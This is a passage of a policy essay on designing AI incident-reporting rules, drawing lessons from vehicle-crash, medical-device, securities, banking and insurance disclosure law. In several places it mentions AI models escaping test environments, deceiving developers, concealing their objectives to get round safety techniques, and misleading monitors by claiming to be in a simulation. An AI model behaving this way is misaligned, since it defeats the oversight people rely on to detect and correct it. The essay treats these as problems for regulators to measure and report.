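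The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, objected that NHTSA had not properly weighed the extra burden against the practical benefit. It was fair to ask for evidence, because NHTSA expected the volume of incident reports to more than double and was already following up fewer than one in five non-fatal injuries. In a 2025 notice, NHTSA still listed the numbers of complaints, warranty claims and field reports among the data companies must submit.

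### Crashes involving automated driving

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, is closer to AI incident reporting. It requires more than 100 named companies to report crashes involving either automated systems that do all of the driving under certain conditions or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

The trigger is well drafted because a crash can qualify if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. If the order had covered only crashes in which the system was in use at impact, a company could have left out any crash in which the software handed control back to the driver a second earlier. NHTSA also defines technical terms at length. In an information request for a later defect investigation, it defined the task of driving as steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to objects, planning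 manoeuvres and signalling.

Under the original order, companies had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to update the report. A crash was serious if it involved a death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag going off, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies reported minor crashes of fully automated systems monthly.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed these terms. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash that qualifies only because a vehicle was towed, and they must report a minor crash of an automated vehicle only if it involves more than $1,000 of property damage. The longer deadline may improve the reports by giving companies time to check what happened. The higher thresholds save work, but because of them, a fall in reports after June 2025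 does not show that the systems became safer. NHTSA could have kept the figures comparable over time by asking for just a monthly count of the crashes that companies no longer had to describe.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely did so in the order's first years, so readers could see that a Tesla had crashed with driver assistance on, but not what the car had done. NHTSA could still read the full reports, so the redactions mattered most to outside researchers, who might otherwise have noticed patterns the agency missed.

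The published crash totals cannot be used to rank companies, as NHTSA warns, because they do not account for miles driven and because companies differ in how they learn about crashes. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others find out only if a driver complains or a lawyer writes. Suppose one carmaker's system is involved in 100 crashes and the company hears about 90 of them, while a competitor's is involved in 300 and the competitor hears about 30. The first system would appear to have three times as many crashes as the second, although it actually had a third as many.

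A developer that monitors its AI agents closely faces the same unfair comparison. A regulator could partly correct for this by asking for the number of monitored runs. It could also ask who discovered each incident. If outsiders discovered most of a developer's incidents, its own monitoring is probably missing many others.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires an individual report for each adverse event involving a medical device. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report after it learns of information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

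Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again. If California's AI law had used this test, OpenAI could not have relied on the absence of injuries in the Hugging Face break-in. It could still have disputed whether a second break-in was "likely" to hurt anyone, so it would help to add a list of events that developers must always report.

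Under the FDA's rules, a report is also not an admission that the device caused the harm. This makes it easier for a company to report before it knows the cause, and an AI incident form could easily include the same statement.

Starting in the late 1990s, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let manufacturers obtain exemptions from filing individual reports of well-understood problems with a particular device and send periodic spreadsheets instead. This made sense because a reviewer learns very little from the thousandth report of a familiar fault. But the FDA's public database of device reports did not include the spreadsheets, and the doctors and researchers who searched it believed it was reasonably complete.

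In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the non-public files since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions, so a surgeon who checked the public database would have seen fewer than 1% of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data, about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. A replacement scheme still lets manufacturers summarise many malfunctions, but the summaries appear in the public database.

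The FDA could have prevented much of the harm by publishing, beside each device, the number of additional reports it held in summary form. An AI regulator that publishes some incidents and keeps others confidential should publish the number of confidential ones, because readers may otherwise assume that the published incidents are the only ones.

Individual reporting has not produced a complete record either. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting still depends on a nurse suspecting the device, the hospital passing the problem on, and the manufacturer deciding that it qualifies. The FDA continues to warn that its reports cannot be used to calculate how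 often a device fails, partly because of under-reporting and partly because it does not know how many devices are in use.

### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, and it does not require a report for each accident.

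The commission's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, but should normally take no more than ten working days. The rules also specify when a company counts as knowing something. The commission generally assumes that information reaches the chief executive within five working days of reaching an employee who could be expected to understand its significance. It also treats the company as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation would have revealed.

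Those assumptions rule out two common excuses. GM could not have defended itself by saying that only an engineer had worked out why the Saturn lost power. An AI developer could not defend itself by saying it hadn't read its logs, if a reasonable company would have searched them. New York's AI law, which uses a "reasonable belief" test, only partly rules out these excuses.

Section 15(b) leaves too much to companies' judgement. A company has to decide whether a hazard is "substantial" and a risk "unreasonable", and it has a commercial reason to decide that they are not. The commission can penalise a company for not reporting, but only if it finds out. In 2005 Graco, a maker of children's products, agreed to pay $4 million for failing to report injuries and deaths promptly.

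In *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"*, Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that investigates product hazards, alleges that after the fine Graco left a death linked to a child car seat out of its answers to NHTSA's questions, its defect notice and its early-warning reports. Graco's website assured customers that there had been "no reported injuries" from the harness buckles, but whether that was true depends on which reports the company counts.

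A single section 15(b) report can cover a hazard that has caused one accident or a hundred, so the reports are of little use for measuring trends. A regulator can instead use them to decide when to start asking questions.

### What carries over to AI developers

The rules about who knows what, who must sign and what a company must do before it answers "unknown" apply to AI developers almost unchanged, because they concern how companies behave rather than what they make. The need for inspections also carries over. For more than a decade, NHTSA had the legal power to check companies' records but did not use it. AI laws that grant similar powers will achieve little unless regulators have the time and budget to use them.

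Other parts of these reporting systems depend on products that can be counted. NHTSA knows how many cars of each model a company has built, and every car has an identification number that links a crash to a model, an engine and a factory. AI models have no obvious equivalent unit. One copy may handle millions of conversations, a developer may change the model or its instructions without renaming it, and the same model may be much more dangerous with internet access than without. A regulator therefore has to define a unit to count, such as an agent run, and require companies to record the exact model version and the tools it could use.

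A single case can reveal more about an AI model than about a car. One car may stall because of a badly made switch that other cars don't have, but every copy of a released AI model has the same weights. If one copy breaks out of a test environment, others could do the same in similar circumstances. An agency still needs to know how often this happens, but it has less reason to wait for a pattern before it acts.

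The older systems also rely on people who can recognise an injury. A crash leaves a police report, and a grieving family may hire a lawyer, whose letter triggers the carmaker's duty to report. When a model deceives its developer in an internal test, there is no victim to report it. Even when an AI system harms people, the evidence may be scattered. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare AI with pesticides, for which reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, among others. They recommend opening several reporting channels to people who may each have seen part of an incident. This is good advice for harm that happens outside the developer's premises, but the only evidence of failures inside them comes from the developer's own staff, contractors and logs.

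Wei and Heim also studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. A company that expects a fine has reason to say less. In aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, therefore runs a confidential scheme for voluntary reports. AI regulators could copy it for near misses that employees notice. But GM's answers to the death inquiries show the risk of replacing compulsory reporting with a voluntary scheme. NHTSA made the most important question optional, and for years GM chose not to answer it.

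## Lessons from securities, banking and insurance disclosure

Carmakers and device makers mostly report the kinds of events that a regulator has listed. Financial law often leaves more to the discloser's judgement. A company that sells shares must disclose certain facts because an investor would want to know them, and a bank must report customers whose transactions look suspicious. In Britain, insurance buyers had to volunteer anything that might affect the insurer's decision, until Parliament replaced that duty for consumers in 2012 and reformed it for businesses in 2015.

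### What a reasonable investor would want to know

American securities law relies on a materiality test, under which a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable recipient's decision. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), after a shareholder complained that two companies had left facts out of a document sent to shareholders before a vote. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court feared that this standard would lead companies worried about lawsuits to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", so it required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important.

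That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of Basic, a maker of materials for steel furnaces that had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. Representatives of the eventual buyer had been talking to Basic's officers and directors since September 1976. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that the talks did not become material until the companies had agreed on the deal's price and structure. The court rejected this and held that materiality depends on balancing the probability of an event against its magnitude.

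Suppose Northfield, the invented AI developer, is worth $10 billion. A 10% chance of a merger that would add $5 billion to its value is worth $500 million, or 5% of the company. A 90% chance of losing a contract worth $50 million has an expected cost of $45 million, or less than 0.5%. The merger will probably not happen, but an investor would still care more about it than about the contract. The court did not reduce the test to this multiplication or set a percentage above which a fact becomes material.

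This approach suits AI near misses better than a rule that applies only after somebody is hurt, because a small chance of an enormous loss can count. But the developer has to estimate the chance. If Northfield thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that an escaped model will do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100,000. At one in a thousand, it is $100 million. Nobody has the data to show which estimate is right, so a lawyer who prefers not to disclose can choose the lower one.

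### Half-truths and omissions

Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored, among other things, high-sulphur fuel oil. An international rule would restrict the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss how this would affect its business. Its share price fell by about 41% in February 2018, when it announced that customers were renting less storage. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, requires companies to disclose known trends and uncertainties. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie had broken this rule.

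In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that one part of the main rule against securities fraud does not let investors sue over a company's silence unless that silence makes something the company said misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, which is a pure omission, with one who tells them only that he had dessert, which is a half-truth.

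After the decision, a company can still break the law by staying silent. As the Supreme Court pointed out, the SEC can punish a company for breaking its disclosure rules. Investors can also sue under a separate law if a company leaves required facts out of a registration statement, the document it files before selling new shares to the public.

The distinction in *Macquarie* helps a drafter see the effect of a question, although the case does not govern reports to AI regulators and AI laws have their own rules against false statements. Suppose Northfield's models have escaped from their test environment 12 times.

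| Request | Northfield's reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| No request | Nothing | Pure omission |
| "Describe how you contain models during tests." | "We test every model in an isolated environment." | Arguably a half-truth, since the isolation failed 12 times |
| "How many times did a model leave its test environment?" | The space is blank | An omission that the official can see |
| "How many times did a model leave its test environment?" | "Three" | False |

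With the general question, the agency would have to argue about what the reply implied. It would have no such argument over the number.

### Fixed and general items in Regulation S-K

Regulation S-K is the SEC's main list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Some of its items are prescribed in detail. Companies must report the pay of their chief executive, finance chief and three other top executives in a table with set columns. When a government body pursues a company under environmental law, the company must by default disclose the case unless it reasonably expects penalties below $300,000. It can choose a higher threshold, up to a limit, if it discloses the figure. A large company using the default must therefore disclose a case likely to bring a $400,000 penalty, even if it considers that amount trivial.

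Other items state a principle and leave the details to the company. The best known requires companies to disclose "risk factors", the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. This requirement can cover a danger that no official foresaw, but it also lets a company describe every danger in general terms.

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the typical American annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for almost all of the growth. Over the same period, the reports became more repetitive and used more boilerplate, or stock wording that could appear in any company's report.

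Risk-factor disclosures still have some value. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to more specific reports.

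The changes from one report to the next may be the most useful part of a company's disclosures. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared the wording of American companies' successive reports from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording tended to do worse afterwards, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Investors were slow to notice, so buying shares in companies that had not changed their reports and betting against those that had rewritten them earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict.

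The SEC tried to reduce boilerplate in 2020. A company whose risk factors exceed 15 pages must now add a summary of no more than two pages and put generic risks at the end under their own heading. An AI regulator that uses a general question could go further and require developers to mark everything they have added, changed or deleted since the last report. This would take developers very little work, and officials would not have to reread unchanged text.

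Stock wording can also mislead once the risk it describes has occurred. In 2024 the SEC fined Unisys, a technology company, $4 million for describing the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data. A drafter can prevent this by adding the yes-or-no question "Has this happened in the past three years?" beside each risk.

### Four days to report a cyberattack

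In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule giving listed companies four business days to report a material cyberattack. The company had to describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely effect on the business. It did not have to publish technical details that would help an attacker. If it lacked some of the required information, it had to say so and file an amendment once it had that information. The attorney general could delay publication for reasons of national security or public safety.

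The four days began only when the company decided that the attack was material. A company that found a break-in on a Monday and made that decision two weeks later would have had until the Friday of that week to report it, 18 days after discovery. The SEC required companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" but set no number of days. For an AI incident, whose significance may take weeks to establish, a deadline that starts at discovery is safer.

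Companies soon began to use the new form for attacks they had not found to be material. In January 2024, Microsoft used it to report that hackers linked to the Russian state had read some employees' emails, but said the attack had not materially affected its operations. In May, an SEC official, Erik Gerding, encouraged companies to report such attacks under a different heading so that investors could tell which attacks companies considered material. A regulator that wants early notices can avoid this confusion by adding a "not yet determined" box to the form.

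### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic filed a registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times before its shares began trading in November. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent document. An official reading 250 words a minute would need more than four and a half hours to read them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

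But Anthropic wrote these warnings for shareholders and worded them accordingly. Passages quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describe models developing too fast for adequate safeguards, then name harm to Anthropic's business as the consequence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

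The most informative safety disclosure came from edits to one passage, about the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced how Anthropic's account changed, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported the wording about an "imminent" crossing.

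| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the last version, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns expected progress across the company. A regulator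 that had asked only about released models would have received a reassuring answer the day before the company reported crossing the threshold.

The filing shows the value and limits of materiality. Anthropic replaced a hypothetical warning with an admission within a week, which Unisys had failed to do. Liability for what it told buyers of its shares probably encouraged this, though Anthropic also has a record of disclosing safety problems voluntarily. But it did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR, which had access to some of Anthropic's internal data, said the company's redactions kept it from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

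The SEC did not check the safety claims in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff review such documents for missing or unclear disclosures but do not test AI models.

### Investors and safety regulators need different facts

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose Northfield is worth $10 billion and there is a 1% chance that one of its models will cause $200 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $2 billion, which is 20 times the shareholders' expected loss of $100 million, and the gap grows with the size of the disaster. Insurance might not close the gap. Anthropic warned in its filing that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported.

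Investors may also have no reason to care about a near miss. If a model escapes but does no damage, and no customer hears about it, the company's profits are unchanged. For a safety regulator, that escape may be the most important event of the year. The regulator has little use for much of what investors want, such as the number of customers that spend more than $1 million.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic should publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to other people. Chakravorti runs a register of 103 AI risks and compared it with the filing, which mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. The proposed statement would have to cover who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule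 it. These are good questions for a regulator too, but Anthropic could choose which harms to describe in a voluntary statement.

A drafter who borrows the word "material" should therefore specify whose decision the fact might affect. "Material to the agency's decision whether to investigate, test or restrict a model" would cover an escape that caused no harm, which "material" alone might not, given its history in securities law. Under this wording, as under Arnold and Llerena's proposed trigger, developers would have to guess what officials think, so it works best as a catch-all after a list of events that always count as material.

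### When banks report too much

American banks must file a suspicious-activity report if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves money from crime, is designed to evade reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. They must normally file within 30 days of detecting the facts that might require a report. They are not allowed to tell the customer about the report, and the law protects them from being sued for filing it.

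Banks filed about 62,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, when the current system began. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial businesses filed 4.6 million. Most attract little attention. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, found that among banks that kept track, the median bank received follow-up from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. Investigators may use a report without contacting the bank, so the share they use is probably higher.

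Előd Takáts (2007), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explained how heavier fines can make banks' reports of suspicious transactions less useful. A bank cannot be sure which transactions are criminal, and the government cannot easily observe how carefully the bank has checked them. But the government can fine the bank for not reporting a transaction that is later found to be criminal. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions it finds less suspicious. In the extreme case, it reports every transaction, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

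A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let q be the chance that a transaction is criminal, d the chance that an unreported crime comes to light, F the fine and c the cost of filing a report. The bank will report if:

q × d × F > c

Suppose each report costs a bank $100 and one unreported crime in ten comes to light. If the fine for failing to report a crime is $100,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. Raising the fine to $10 million lowers that threshold to 0.01%.

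Now suppose the bank handles a million transactions. For 1,000 of them the chance of a crime is 50%, for 99,000 it is 0.5%, and for the other 900,000 it is 0.02%. The government has the staff to investigate 1,000 reports and cannot tell from reading them which are the most suspicious.

| Fine for a missed crime | Reports filed | Expected crimes among them | Expected crimes found in 1,000 investigations |
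|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $1 million | 100,000 | 995 | About 10 |
| $10 million | 1,000,000 | 1,175 | About 1 |

With the highest fine, the government receives more than twice as many true reports as with the lowest, but finds almost none of the crimes. Takáts noted that American banks had responded to higher fines by filing more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell.

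Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would restore the 1% threshold even with the $10 million fine. A fee would make little sense for AI incidents, because it would discourage the early warnings that a regulator most wants. Cutting fines is also risky, because a bank that expects no serious penalty may not look for suspicious transactions at all. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over about six years.

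A better remedy for AI is to base reporting less on suspicion. If a developer must report every model that reaches an outside computer without permission, a larger fine does not make a harmless run reportable, because whether the model reached the computer is a matter of fact. If the developer must instead report anything that "may indicate" a loss of control, a larger fine will produce more reports of less serious behaviour. Where a judgement is unavoidable, the agency can ask for a severity grade and the fact that best supports it. But if the fine depends on the grade, developers will learn to mark everything as severe.

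Banks also have to report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they are suspicious. Banks filed 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, so a precise trigger does not guarantee a manageable number. A precise trigger can also be easy to avoid. Some customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones, which is a crime if the aim is to prevent a report. An AI developer could similarly divide a long test into short ones to stay below a reporting threshold, unless the threshold applies to the total of related runs.

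American authorities have tried to reduce defensive reporting. In October 2025, the Treasury's financial-crime unit and banking regulators clarified that a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious-activity report. They also confirmed that banks do not have to document a decision not to file one. A Senate bill introduced that month would raise the threshold for filing from $5,000 to $10,000.

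AI developers should record each decision not to report an incident, even though dropping such records makes sense for banks, which consider millions of alerts. A one-line note on each decision would let an inspector draw a sample and check whether the company was applying the definition correctly.

### Who has to think of the question

Until 2013, a person buying insurance in Britain had to disclose every fact that would influence a prudent insurer, even if the insurer had not asked. If the customer left out such a fact and this affected the insurer's decision, the insurer could cancel the policy from the start and refuse every claim.

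In *Lambert v Co-operative Insurance Society* (1975), a woman had insured her own and her husband's jewellery. When she renewed the policy, she did not mention that her husband had recently gone to prison for dishonesty, and the insurer had not asked. She later claimed £311 for lost jewellery. The Court of Appeal upheld the insurer's refusal to pay, although one judge thought she was unlikely to have realised that she had to mention the conviction.

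The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 abolished consumers' duty to volunteer information to insurers. Consumers must instead take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts when they answer the insurer's questions. A court judging whether they took reasonable care considers how clear and specific the questions were, so an insurer that asks a vague question bears some of the risk of a poor answer.

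The penalty now depends on how much the customer was at fault. If a customer deliberately or recklessly misleads the insurer, the insurer can still refuse every claim. If the customer was only careless, the outcome depends on how the insurer would have responded to a correct answer. For example, if the customer paid £200 but the insurer would have charged £400, the insurer pays half of the claim.

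Parliament kept a duty to volunteer information for businesses, which know their own risks better than an insurer can. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must make a "fair presentation" of the risk. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more questions. The disclosure must also be reasonably clear and accessible, partly to prevent "data dumping", in which a business hands over a mass of unsorted documents and leaves the insurer to find the material facts. By this standard, the 271,000 pages that General Motors sent American vehicle regulators would have needed at least an index and some explanation.

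Like the American rules on consumer products, the 2015 act specifies what a business is treated as knowing. This includes what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, and anything a reasonable search would have revealed.

A narrow question can weaken a general duty to disclose. In *Ristorante v Zurich* (2021), an insurer had asked a bar owner whether any owner or director of the business had ever been subject to insolvency proceedings. The bar owner answered no, although its directors had been involved in other companies that went into liquidation. The High Court held that the answer was true, because the question did not cover those companies, and that by asking a limited question the insurer had given up its right to be told about their insolvencies. A safety regulator that asks "Has a released model escaped?" could face a similar argument about unreleased models.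 Its request should state that specific questions do not limit any general duty to disclose.

AI developers resemble the businesses in this law more than the consumers, because they know things an official would not think to ask about and employ people who can judge what is important. The consumer rule suits the fixed items on a form, while a duty of fair presentation suits the open question that follows them. The proportionate penalty for honest mistakes is also worth copying, since a developer that expects the maximum fine for any error has reason to obscure its answer with qualifications. But while an insurer can work out the premium it would have charged, a regulator would find it much harder to prove what it would have done with a correct safety report, so it should set the lower penalties in advance.

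### Quarterly filings for AI research

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation that adapts two SEC forms to AI: the quarterly report and the short notice that companies file when something important happens between reports. The filings would cover only the automation of AI research, because faster research could make every other danger develop faster than regulators can update their rules.

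The duty would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter, they would report measures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. They would also report the share of the AI's output that a human had examined. Figures that a company can only estimate, such as how many researchers its AI systems are equivalent to, would be supplementary. A developer that discovered a material change between reports would have four business days to file a notice.

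The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for mistakes they found and corrected in good faith.

This would give officials much of what Anthropic's investors did not get. A regulator that received the same measures every quarter could see the company approaching its threshold, instead of learning about it from an edited paragraph. ARI does not list forecasts among the required measures, but they would be worth adding, since Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models. Confidentiality would also remove much of the reason for leaving forecasts out.

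The share of work that humans examine is a particularly useful measure. Suppose Northfield's staff check 500 of the 10,000 changes that its AI agents make to its code in one quarter, and 500 of 1,000,000 a year later. The company could truthfully report that human oversight had continued, even though the share examined had fallen from 5% to 0.05%.

The weak point is the notice of a "material change". ARI starts the four-day deadline at discovery, which improves on the SEC's cyberattack rule, but it leaves the details of measurement to later regulations. Without a numerical threshold, each developer would decide for itself what was material, and it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards, as Anthropic admitted it had. The regulations could instead require a notice whenever the share of research computing used for autonomous work has risen by ten percentage points since the last filing.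 A developer whose share rose by three points a month would never have to send a notice, because each quarterly report would reset the count after a nine-point rise. The regulator would still see the increase in the quarterly reports, provided that developers had to keep measuring the share in the same way.

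## Keeping answers accurate, and the legal limits on asking

A company can answer even a precise question falsely. It has less reason to do so if a false answer would hurt it more than an honest one and is likely to be noticed. Regulators can influence both conditions through the terms they attach to a request, but courts will not enforce every request a regulator would like to make.

### Rules on false answers

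California's act, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misstating how they follow their own safety frameworks. The act exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely believed that no model had escaped, but never asked the team that ran the tests, could lose the exemption.

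The fines apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk but would face no fine under the act.

New York copied both the prohibition and the exemption, according to the amended text from the New York State Senate. The EU's rule is broader. Article 101 of the AI Act sets fines for any "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether the error is negligent or deliberate, and the European Commission must mention these fines in each Article 91 request.

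The word "incomplete" matters most when a regulator asks for a complete list. Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, has had 12 escapes and lists 11, describing each accurately. In the EU, it has supplied incomplete information. In California, the attorney general would have to show that the omitted escape was a critical safety incident, which few escapes are, or that the list was misleading about catastrophic risk.

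| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can be fined for | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and missing reports | The same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and missing ones |
| Honest mistakes | Exempt if reasonable | Exempt if reasonable | Exempt unless negligent |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
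| Who imposes it | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |

Both states had considered much larger fines. California's late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's original figures as $10 million and $30 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) described the reduced fines as "modest".

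### What a lie would cost

A company that cares only about money will hide an incident if disclosure would cost it more than the fine it expects for hiding it. Let B be the cost of disclosure, p the chance that the regulator discovers the lie and wins the case, and F the fine. The company tells the truth if:

p × F > B

Suppose Northfield has annual turnover of $20 billion, and reporting an escape would delay a product and cost it $50 million. It thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined if it doesn't report.

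| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Chance of a fine needed to make honesty cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | None is high enough |
| EU | $600 million | $60 million | Just over 8% |

Under either state law, Northfield would save money by lying even if it were certain to be caught. California fines each violation, but Northfield would have to hide more than 500 separately punishable incidents before its expected fine exceeded $50 million. The EU's maximum fine would make lying cost more than it saved, but if the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would fall to $6 million and lying would save money again.

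The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the reaction of the company's own staff, which may worry a large developer more than a $1 million fine. It also suggests that a regulator with a low maximum fine should focus on checking more answers. Legislatures set F, but an agency can raise p through these checks, and at a 30% chance of detection the expected fine triples.

Heavier fines can cause over-reporting when the duty is to report suspicions, as happened at American banks, but a fine for misstating a number in a log carries less of that risk. A more relevant worry is that developers will write less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, readers debated whether punishing false statements about catastrophic risk would discourage companies from discussing it. One replied that the penalty does more good than harm if the law also requires companies to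 discuss the risk in enough detail. That seems right, and it is another reason to prefer fixed items. A company can avoid a penalty for misleading prose by writing vaguely, which it can't do when a form requires a number.

### Signatures and searches

A signature is worth little if the person who signs knows nothing about the answer. The AI Act requires people with authority to represent the company to supply the information, and authority is not the same as knowledge. A drafter can close that gap by specifying what the signatory must have done:

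> The chief safety officer shall certify that the heads of training, testing and security have each read this answer and been asked whether it omits any case they know of, and that every case they named is either included or listed separately with the reason for leaving it out.

With this wording, the chief safety officer could not use the excuse that nobody had told them about an escape. A manager who knew of one would have to lie to a colleague to hide it, which is harder than staying silent.

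A company describing its search should name the logs it covered and give their dates, the search terms or model it used, the number of results, and how many of them a person read. These details let an official judge a nil return and let an inspector repeat the search.

An agency can also ask the company to measure how well its search works. Northfield could plant 50 artificial records of escapes among its real logs before searching. If the search finds 40 of them, it catches about 80% of such cases. If it also finds 12 real escapes, the true number is probably about 15. If it finds no real escapes, a single one would still have had a 20% chance of going unnoticed. The estimate will be too optimistic if the artificial cases are easier to spot than the real ones. Real cases can be hard to spot because the model's own statements can mislead monitors. In Anthropic's worst break-in, the monitors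 accepted the model's statements that it was in a simulation.

### Corrections, records and follow-up questions

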